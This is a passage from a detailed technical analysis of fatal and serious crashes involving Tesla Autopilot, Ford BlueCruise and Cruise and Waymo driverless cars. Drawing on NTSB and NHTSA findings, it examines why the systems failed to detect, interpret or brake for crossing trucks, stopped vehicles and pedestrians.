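Better perception might not have been enough, because the industry had designed automatic emergency braking to avoid rear-end collisions. Mobileye made this point in a statement carried by Electrek soon after Brown's death became public, adding that the systems of the day were not designed to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. It planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018.

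NHTSA's report traces the exclusion to a research project that began in 2007. The project's engineers developed automatic braking tests and validated them for rear-end crashes. They also built tests for vehicles crossing straight ahead or turning across the car's path, but no system they tried could respond to such vehicles reliably. The crossing vehicle spent so little time in the sensors' field of view that the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. The project's report gave two further reasons for leaving such crashes out: the events leading up to them are hard to predict, and a system sensitive enough to brake for them might also brake when it should not.

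NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers, and none said that its automatic emergency braking was designed to brake for crossing traffic in any car through model year 2016. The agency also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the staged rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic artificial vehicle crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

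By that standard, the braking system met its specification at Williston, and the fault lay in the specification, which left out a common and deadly type of crash. Tesla, however, had described its system as more capable. In a reply to Mobileye quoted in The Verge's *Tesla and Mobileye disagree on lack of emergency braking*, the company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had triggered emergency braking for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path that matched a consistent radar signature. Tesla did not limit this description to the rear ends of vehicles or to a direction of travel. The two federal reports confirm that the car had a similar function. According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the car could brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. At Williston, cruise control was on and a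 trailer was in the car's path.

Judged by this second description, the car arguably failed to do something Tesla had designed it to do. This is uncertain for two reasons. The road surface continues under a trailer, so a test for interruptions of the ground plane may detect only the trailer's wheels, not its body. The requirement also applied only when both sensors had detected the object, so missing the trailer completely, which is the most serious perception failure, would not violate it.

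### Tesla's radar update

Four months after the crash, Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced a change aimed at the overhead-sign problem. Tesla proposed to let the radar, which until then had only supplemented the camera, trigger braking without the camera's confirmation.

Tesla acknowledged that the concave bottom of a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle to radar. A sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips beneath it, often appears to be on a collision course with the car, and neither GPS nor map data was precise enough about height to rule out a collision. By the time the slope changed and the car could tell whether it would hit the object, it would be too late to brake.

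Tesla's solution used data from the whole fleet. At first, cars would only record the positions of stationary radar objects and where they would have braked. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a list to ignore. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake gently on radar alone. Braking would rise to full force as the system became about 99.99 percent certain of a collision.

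This was a sensible idea because signs, unlike trucks, stay in place. A trailer across an open road would not be on the list, however much it resembled a sign. Fowler (2016), in *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*, reported that Musk thought the update probably would have prevented the Williston crash.

### Delray Beach, 2019

On 1 March 2019, a similar crash killed the 50-year-old driver of a 2018 Model 3 on his usual route to work. He was heading south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. At 6:17 a.m., a truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign without fully stopping, then pulled out across the southbound lanes. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath, losing its roof. It coasted for another 1,680 feet (512 metres).

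The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, records that the driver engaged Autopilot by switching on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel. There was no collision warning, no automatic braking and no evasive action.

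He had less time than Brown. The truck was crossing at about 11 mph, or 16 feet per second, and the car hit it a little over 40 feet behind its front end. At a steady speed, the front of the truck would have entered the car's path slightly less than three seconds before impact. This is consistent with security video, which shows the truck starting across after another car passed in front of it about four seconds before the crash. To stop from 69 mph at 1 g, a computer with a 0.2-second delay needs 1.8 seconds of warning, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 3.1. Automatic braking could have stopped the car even if it had responded only when the truck was entering the lane, but a driver would have had to react earlier, while the truck was pulling out. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

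Tesla gave the NTSB a fuller account of the perception failure than it had for Williston. It said that the camera system did not "consistently detect and track" the crossing truck as either an object or a threat, and that nothing the camera detected ever matched an object in the radar data. "Consistently" suggests that the camera system may have detected the truck intermittently, in which case the fault would resemble the unstable tracking in Tempe more than a complete failure to detect it. The lack of a match does not show what the radar detected, since the radar could have tracked the trailer all the way across the road without producing one.

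Tesla also told the NTSB that it had not designed the collision warning or AEB to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. Perfect detection would therefore not have been enough to make the car brake automatically. Designing the AEB for crossing trucks would not have been enough either, because such a function depends on steady detection, which the car lacked.

Tesla's description of the 2019 system also conflicts with its 2016 plans. The company told the NTSB that AEB required radar and camera to agree, a requirement the radar update was meant to remove. Tesla said in 2016 that cars would brake on radar alone only if evidence showed that false alarms would be rare. It may never have judged the evidence good enough, or it may have dropped the feature when it changed its hardware. The NTSB does not explain the difference. Either way, the remedy that Musk thought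 would probably have saved Brown did not stop the car at Delray Beach.

### What changed between the crashes

Tesla had replaced much of the technology in the intervening three years. Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership after the Williston crash, according to eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash*. Electrek reported in September 2016 that Bosch was Tesla's radar supplier.

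| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear afternoon, sun behind the car | Just before dawn, no street lighting |
| Forward-facing cameras | One | Three main cameras, plus two angled to the sides |
| Image processing | Mobileye EyeQ3 | Tesla's vision system, after the split with Mobileye |
| Forward radar | Yes; Bosch was the supplier in 2016 | Yes; the NTSB does not name the supplier |
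| Condition for automatic braking | Camera and radar agree | Camera and radar agree |
| Crossing traffic within the AEB's design | No | No |

The second crash weakens the explanations specific to the first. It happened before dawn, so a bright sky cannot have hidden the trailer, and the car no longer used Mobileye's chip, so Mobileye's set of rear-end images cannot explain the failure. Tesla's account of Williston may still be correct, and a different weakness, such as poor light, may have caused the failure at Delray Beach, though the trailer there had working amber side lights and reflective tape along its lower edge.

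The system certainly still required the camera and radar to agree, and its automatic emergency braking was still meant for rear-end crashes. New cameras and a new image processor could not change either of these design choices. Tesla later removed the radar from its new cars.

Two crashes are not enough to show how often such failures happened. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many trucks crossed in front of Teslas on Autopilot and how often the cars responded correctly, and nobody has published such a count. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with automated control systems in use, partly because it lacked figures of this kind.

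### Where drivers could use Autopilot

Tesla told drivers in its manuals to use Autosteer on roads without cross traffic, where neither crash could have happened. The manual for Brown's car limited it to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Vehicles can join or leave a limited-access road only by ramps. By 2019, Tesla's published conditions specified areas with no cross traffic. US 441 had 34 intersecting roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash site, and guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its gate each day.

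The software did not enforce these limits. Drivers could turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The car at Williston had map data that classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway", which let Brown set any speed up to 90 mph. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. US-27A had both, but its divider had gaps through which trucks could turn across oncoming traffic. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, added that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A "is arguably a highway".

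In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It noted that cars could already determine whether a road was suitable. The other five responded acceptably, but Tesla had not officially responded by the time of the Delray Beach report. During the investigation of another fatal crash, however, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla maintained that attentive drivers could safely use Autopilot on both divided and undivided roads.

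Tesla's reply is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it describes what drivers do less well. The car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, which illustrates the automation complacency that the NTSB described after Tempe. After Williston, Tesla shortened the time before the first reminder and locked drivers out of Autosteer if they ignored too many reminders. But the NTSB considered steering force a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

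In the Delray Beach crash, Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds, too short a time for a reminder to appear. At 69 mph, the first reminder would have come after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. A European rule adopted around the time of the first investigation requires a visual warning after 15 seconds, which would also have been too late. Restricting Autosteer by road type would have prevented the driver from turning it on. He might still have used cruise control and looked away, but he would have had to steer.

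The NTSB gave the same probable cause for both crashes: the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. But it criticized the companies and regulators more sharply after the second crash. For Williston, it said that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by allowing Brown to disengage for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. For Delray Beach, it explicitly named Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits. NHTSA had told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop one and would act if it found a defect.

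## Stopped vehicles and barriers struck at speed under driver assistance

Tesla had not designed its AEB for crossing trucks, but the industry developed AEB for rear-end crashes such as hitting a stopped car in the lane ahead. Even so, in early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph without braking. The crashes, eight days apart in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killed three people.

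Each car had one forward camera behind the windshield, a mid-range radar in the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners. Ford's software fused the camera and radar data and gave each detected vehicle a confidence level from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) required a level of 5, but the forward collision warning had no such threshold. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, so AEB was the only function that could have stopped either car without the driver.

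### Philadelphia: the last two seconds

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, one of the Fords was heading north in the left lane of Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died; one was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car. The weather was clear, but the stopped cars were between two street lights and had little direct light on them.

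The Ford's BlueCruise module saved five readings a second for the two seconds before impact. The table condenses the NTSB's published data. The confidence level was 0 throughout, and the car never requested braking.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, from fused camera and radar data | Label | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71 m (233 ft) ahead, 4.7 m to the right | Moving | None |
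| 1.8 | 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right | Moving | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | "Moving" (default value) | None |
| 0.4 | 15 m (49 ft) ahead, 0.5 m to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0.2 | 8 m (26 ft) ahead, 0.8 m to the left | Stationary | None |
| 0 | At the point of impact | Stationary | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars and was losing control. At 2.0 seconds the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, so a car 233 feet ahead of the Ford and 15 feet to its right was in the centre lane, just past the Elantra. The stationary object at 0.4 seconds matches the Elantra, which stood slightly left of the middle of its lane.

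Between those detections, the module recorded no vehicle for one second while the Ford closed from about 51 metres to 19 metres. According to the NTSB's notes, "no vehicle" means that the system detected nothing within 150 metres. This is hard to take literally because the Genesis had been 71 metres ahead a fifth of a second earlier and could not have left that range. The car tracks several objects at once, but the module probably records only the lead vehicle, meaning the one the software identifies as ahead in the same lane. The gap therefore shows that the software had not classified the Elantra as a lead vehicle, though a sensor may still have detected it.

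The camera system reported no threat at any point, and its checks for blockage and similar problems were normal. An image it saved two seconds before impact shows only lights or reflectors in the distance, but one saved a second later shows the Elantra about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person beside it. The later image is only 120 by 160 pixels, and investigators knew what they were looking for. But the camera had captured the car, so the failure at that point was probably in how the software interpreted the image.

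The driver did not react either. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She was probably also using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The driver-monitoring camera classified her as watching the road for the last five seconds before the crash. When investigators reproduced her posture in a similar car, the system consistently classified looking at a phone as looking through the windshield.

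### Did only the radar detect the Elantra?

The NTSB inferred that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar, because the camera had detected no threat but the fused data contained a stationary vehicle. The software may have treated a radar-only signal as too weak to justify emergency braking, which would explain the confidence level of 0.

The radar explanation is plausible but unproven, because the published data give only the fused result, not the radar's own measurements. The camera may also have helped detect the Elantra without classing it as a threat. The late warning is slightly hard to reconcile with the radar explanation too. Ford's system can issue a warning on radar alone for *moving* objects, but the software had labelled the Elantra stationary by the time of the warning.

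The NTSB notes that radar can fail to distinguish a stopped car from an overpass or bridge abutment, so manufacturers may delay or withhold automatic emergency braking (AEB) when only radar indicates a stationary vehicle. False alarms matter more for AEB than for a warning because they make the car brake.

Ford told investigators that a faster car has to judge objects at longer range, where it is more likely to select the wrong target. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 1 g, a car needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 mph and 59 metres from 72 mph. An 11-foot lane like the one in Philadelphia spans nearly 8 degrees of the sensor's view at 25 metres but only about 3 degrees at 59. At 59 metres, a much smaller error in angle is therefore enough for the system to mistake a car on the shoulder for one in the travel lane, or the reverse.

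NHTSA also opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The closure suggests that some unneeded braking is tolerable, but it doesn't show how often a car that trusted radar alone would brake for bridges.

Ford said it would not expect current camera-and-radar AEB to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at highway speed, at night and with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The owner's manual, however, said AEB could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It warned of limited detection of vehicles without tail lights at night but gave no specific warning about stationary vehicles. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting" and found it unclear whether the system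 should have been expected to activate in time. As at Williston, whether the braking system fell short of its specification depends on which of the manufacturer's descriptions is taken as the specification.

### What braking from 0.4 seconds could have achieved

Suppose the software had trusted its detection at once. At 0.4 seconds the Ford was travelling at 71.7 mph, or 32.1 metres per second. A 0.2-second delay before the brakes took hold would have used half the remaining time and left 6.4 metres for braking. At 1 g, the impact speed would have been

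√(32.1² − 2 × 9.8 × 6.4) ≈ 30.1 metres per second,

or about 67 mph. Brakes that worked at full force instantly would have lowered it only to about 62 mph. The low confidence level therefore made little difference by this stage, because the detection itself came far too late.

A full stop required a braking command at least 1.8 seconds before impact, when the vehicle on record was still the Genesis. If the software had recognised the Elantra one second before impact, when the saved image shows it, braking would have reduced the impact speed somewhat, to about 51 mph by the same calculation.

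The NTSB concluded that at the posted 45 mph the collision warning and AEB would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. It based this on the car's results in tests at lower speeds. How much the systems would have helped depends on how far away the car would have detected the Elantra. If it had detected the Elantra at the same 15 metres and braked immediately, it would still have hit it at about 31 mph. To stop in time, it would have had to detect the Elantra from at least 25 metres away, and the data do not show whether it could.

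### The cut-out scenario

In a cut-out, the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle. A human driver suddenly has to understand a new scene. A driver-assistance system has a similar problem, because the car ahead may have blocked its sensors and it has been adjusting its speed to that car. In the time left before a collision, it has to detect the stopped vehicle, confirm the detection and switch to it as the new lead vehicle. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, includes cut-out tests in which the hidden vehicle appears two or three seconds before a collision would occur.

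The NTSB could not determine whether Philadelphia was such a case, though it looks like one because the Genesis was ahead of the Ford and swerved around the same stopped cars. The module saved only two seconds of data, and by the first reading the Genesis had already moved into the centre lane. Investigators did not know when it had changed lanes or how fast it had been going before it swerved. Without the Genesis or other traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about five seconds away at the Ford's speed.

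Judging by the vehicles' positions, the Genesis probably stopped hiding the Elantra no later than about 2.3 seconds before the crash. At 2.0 seconds before the crash, the Genesis was about 24 feet past the rear of the Elantra. The NTSB calculated that it was then traveling at 48 to 49 mph, or roughly 71 feet per second. At a steady speed, it would have been level with the rear of the Elantra about a third of a second earlier, and it must have left the left lane by then.

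On this estimate, a cut-out could explain only part of the delay, because the Elantra first appeared in the fused data almost two seconds after the Genesis had cleared it. Even so, a very late reveal would have left only about half a second to detect and confirm the Elantra before a full stop became impossible. The estimate is approximate because it combines a recorded distance with a calculated one and ignores any braking by the Genesis.

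### San Antonio: much less data

The earlier crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Ford hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver was heavily intoxicated.

The BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, possibly because the impact cut its power, so there is no camera image, list of detected vehicles or confidence level. Other modules show that AEB was on but that the car never requested it. The NTSB took this to mean that the system had not detected a hazard ahead. But the Philadelphia car made no braking request either, even though its fused data included the Elantra at the end. The San Antonio data therefore fit both a failure to detect the Honda and a late detection that the software did not treat as reliable.

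The scene is easier to interpret than the one in Philadelphia. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 metres), which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Police video shows them lit after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicates that a brake or parking light was on at impact, although a witness could not remember seeing any lights. If the lights were on, the manual's caution about cars without tail lights did not apply.

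The NTSB also ruled out a cut-out. The witness, who was driving ahead of the Ford, had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. She saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates, which was too long for the Ford to have been directly behind her. This kind of failure can therefore happen even when no vehicle ahead hides the stopped one. High speed, darkness and a stationary target were apparently enough, though nobody can say which sensor or software step failed.

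In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for about one second in total, in three short glances between longer looks at the navigation screen. Each glance reset the monitoring system's five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive.

After the two investigations, the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that AEB is always on when the system is in use. Drivers could switch AEB off, but neither of these drivers had, so the change would not have affected either crash. The NTSB's recommendation on speed is more relevant. Ford's speed-limiting function was optional and could be set to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB asked for margins above the limit that account for what the system can do and how complex the road and traffic are.

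### Culver City and Mountain View, 2018

In January 2018 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in slow traffic in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the truck at about 31 mph. The NTSB found that the system had detected a stationary object and issued a collision warning only about half a second before impact. Automatic emergency braking did not activate. Nobody was hurt.

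This crash followed a cut-out, which the data cannot confirm in Philadelphia, and happened at less than half the speed. A car that brakes at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay needs about 13 metres to stop from 31 mph, a distance it would cover in 0.9 seconds at that speed. There was therefore ample time for automatic braking after the other vehicle moved away, but the detection came too late.

The crash at Mountain View that March began with a different perception error. As a Model X on US 101 approached a ramp that split off to the left, Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the gore, the paved triangle between the diverging lanes. The NTSB attributed this to the vision software's limited ability to keep track of the correct lane. At the end of the gore was a crash attenuator, a crushable barrier that protects cars from the concrete behind it. An earlier crash had damaged the attenuator.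 The car sped up from about 62 to 71 mph in the last three seconds because it no longer had a vehicle ahead to follow, then hit the attenuator. The crash killed the driver.

Tesla had not designed the car's collision-avoidance systems to detect an attenuator. They did not detect it, so they gave no warning and did not brake. Better detection of cars would not have helped, because the car hit a barrier. Even if the system had detected the barrier, it would have been correcting the result of its own steering error. The NTSB recalled in its Ford report that the driver had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on.

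### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

Crashes involving first responders prompted NHTSA to investigate Autopilot on a larger scale. The agency published its findings in April 2024 in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 377 because the evidence was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash.

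In 211 of the remaining 579 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The other large groups involved cars that lost grip on slippery roads and drivers who had switched off the steering assistance without realising.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

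| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazards evidently seldom came into view very late. In 101 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least two seconds. A car at 70 mph can stop within the distance it covers in 1.8 seconds at that speed, if it brakes automatically at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay. In principle, then, most of these hazards appeared early enough for good automatic braking. However, the figures do not show when the cars' sensors detected the hazards, and a visible hazard may not yet be in the car's path, as with the turning truck at Williston. NHTSA attributed such crashes to limits in obstacle detection, path planning or both, without separating the two.

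One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those at Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023 a Tesla Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The car was a 2023 model, five model years newer than the one at Delray Beach.

The crash count is probably too low. Tesla learned of crashes mainly through wireless reports from cars whose airbags or similar devices had deployed, and only about 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's wireless reporting had missed. Because reporting was incomplete, the review cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

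NHTSA focused on the drivers. In the crashes where it could examine their reactions, 82 percent either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. It concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough, and described Tesla as an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system usable in many conditions.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all US cars with Autopilot, about 2.03 million. The stated defect was that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that strengthened the controls and showed more clearly whether Autopilot was on. The recall therefore addressed the driver's failure to respond, but did not require Tesla to improve how its cars detected stopped vehicles, crossing trucks or barriers. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* gives the recall as the reason for closing the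 investigation.

The agency opened a follow-up inquiry the same day, announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It listed 20 crashes of the types it had already identified and cited concerns about crashes after the update. Part of the remedy worked only if owners turned it on, and drivers could easily reverse it. When the agency ran tests with the cabin camera covered, it found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

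Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, as of the January 2026 filing in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This rate doesn't measure whether the software works. The follow-up inquiry was probably still open in late 2026, since it has no known closing notice.

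## Failures in driverless cars with cameras, radar and lidar

The Teslas and Fords in the crashes above had no lidar, and most showed no sign of detecting the obstacle until about half a second before impact, if at all. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, ran driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar. These taxis also hit people and objects, but had usually detected them first.

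Extra sensors help mainly with detection, which fails when the perception system leaves an object off its list of objects in the scene. Interpretation fails when the list includes the object but the software gets its label, position or predicted movement wrong, or misjudges its relevance to the car. Planning fails when the software represents the scene accurately but still chooses a bad action.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

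The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the root causes of Cruise's worst crash. Cruise hired Exponent, supplied the data, and released the analysis as an attachment to a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two documents and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left set off after their traffic light turned green. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

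| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event | Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph, accelerating |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of pedestrian and Nissan are consistent with a collision | No response to the danger |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| About −2 | Software begins to lose track of her | Holds its speed, then accelerates gently |
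| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph; software infers a side impact |
| 1.78 | Car comes to a first stop, with her underneath | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | Pull-over begins | Reaches 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 mph |

### What the car tracked and lost

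The Cruise car's detection and labelling worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Lidar detected her 38.3 seconds before the car reached her, and the software labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her consistently. Uber's software did neither for the pedestrian in Tempe. Cruise's software also predicted correctly that she would leave the car's lane in time. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane, although California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

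The software's mistake was to check its forecasts only for whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would cross the Cruise car's planned path, and not for whether the two would collide with each other. For almost two seconds, it had the information needed to foresee the crash next to it but did not use it. Even as the Nissan struck the pedestrian in view of the Cruise car's cameras, the software predicted that neither would enter the car's lane.

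Within a second of that impact, tracking and classification became intermittent, possibly because a person tumbling over a car looks and moves very differently from one standing in a crosswalk. Most of Exponent's account of this stage is redacted, so the published version reports the loss of tracking but doesn't explain it. Exponent found no faulty sensor, computer or software component that could have contributed, so the system apparently worked as built but was not good enough for the situation.

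The Cruise car eventually braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, though it had no accurate track of what occupied it. Being able to brake for something unidentified was a useful safeguard, whereas Uber's design let the repeated relabelling of a pedestrian delay any response to her. But the Cruise car's braking commands came about half a second after the pedestrian it hit had landed in the lane, and it slowed by only 0.5 mph before contact.

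### Whether the car could have stopped

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented the collision. Koopman concludes that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. This is true only if the software needs no time to recognise a person on the road.

The case for an earlier response is much stronger. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was still about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. It could have begun braking at any point in the next two seconds and still stopped short of her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable, even if the ADS had reacted" to the first impact. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

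Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It added a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds, typical for an unexpected hazard at night, to a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's lower estimate for Tempe, this calculation leaves out the extra time a car takes to arrive when it is braking. By Exponent's own 0.78-second deadline, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact within 2.1 seconds could have stopped. The conclusion holds for most of Exponent's range of reaction times but not for the fastest drivers, and a computer should react faster than they do.

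According to Koopman, Cruise staff used terms like "insane hypothetical" for the demand to track a pedestrian through such an impact. The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, but Koopman argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of traffic and that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to the vast majority of them.

### The pull-over

The worst error came after the car hit the pedestrian. Cruise's collision detection software detected the impact and then selected between an emergency stop, after which the car stays put, and a pull-over to the outermost lane. The selection depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software determined from tracking data from just before contact.

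By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg. The tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software inferred a side impact, which called for the less drastic pull-over. Her unstable classification did not affect this decision, because at this step the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

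The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had misjudged the impact.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made the left rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the system registered a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

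Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that a driverless car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This would have worked here despite the tracking error and the wrong map, because the software did register a possible collision with a person. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

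Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, covered 950 driving systems. Cruise changed the collision detection software and said the car would have remained stationary with the update. It estimated that without the update, the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The recall did not address the earlier errors. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision even though the car took avoiding action. The agency closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. It did not rule on whether the software should have anticipated the danger.

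### A bus that bends

Six months before that crash, on 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus on Haight Street in San Francisco. The car detected the front and rear sections of the bus as it pulled out from its stop. The rear section then swung across the car's view and hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (April 2023), the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow. But the bus was slowing, and the car braked too late.

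The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* put the impact at 10 mph and attributed it to the car being unable to "see" the bus's rear section. According to Cruise's filing, however, the rear section was the part in view. The car therefore failed to interpret a bus it had detected. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" (Claims Journal, 2023).

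Uber's software in Tempe discarded past measurements that it needed, whereas Cruise's software relied too long on an inference about something it could no longer measure. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and had a corrected version in its cars two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 driving systems.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo filed the six recalls below between February 2024 and June 2026. Companies write these filings themselves, and the filings contain far less data than an NTSB report. In all six, Waymo left the entry for the cause blank or marked it as not reported, so the causes have to be inferred from its descriptions of the defects. The last column is a judgment based on those descriptions.

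| Recall | Vehicles | Fix | Failure to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | Software update | Interpret |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | Software and map updates | Interpret |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Software update | Detect, plan or both |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | Interpret and plan |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive | Plan |
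| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software and new operating procedures, not yet in place when Waymo filed | Detect or interpret, plan or both |

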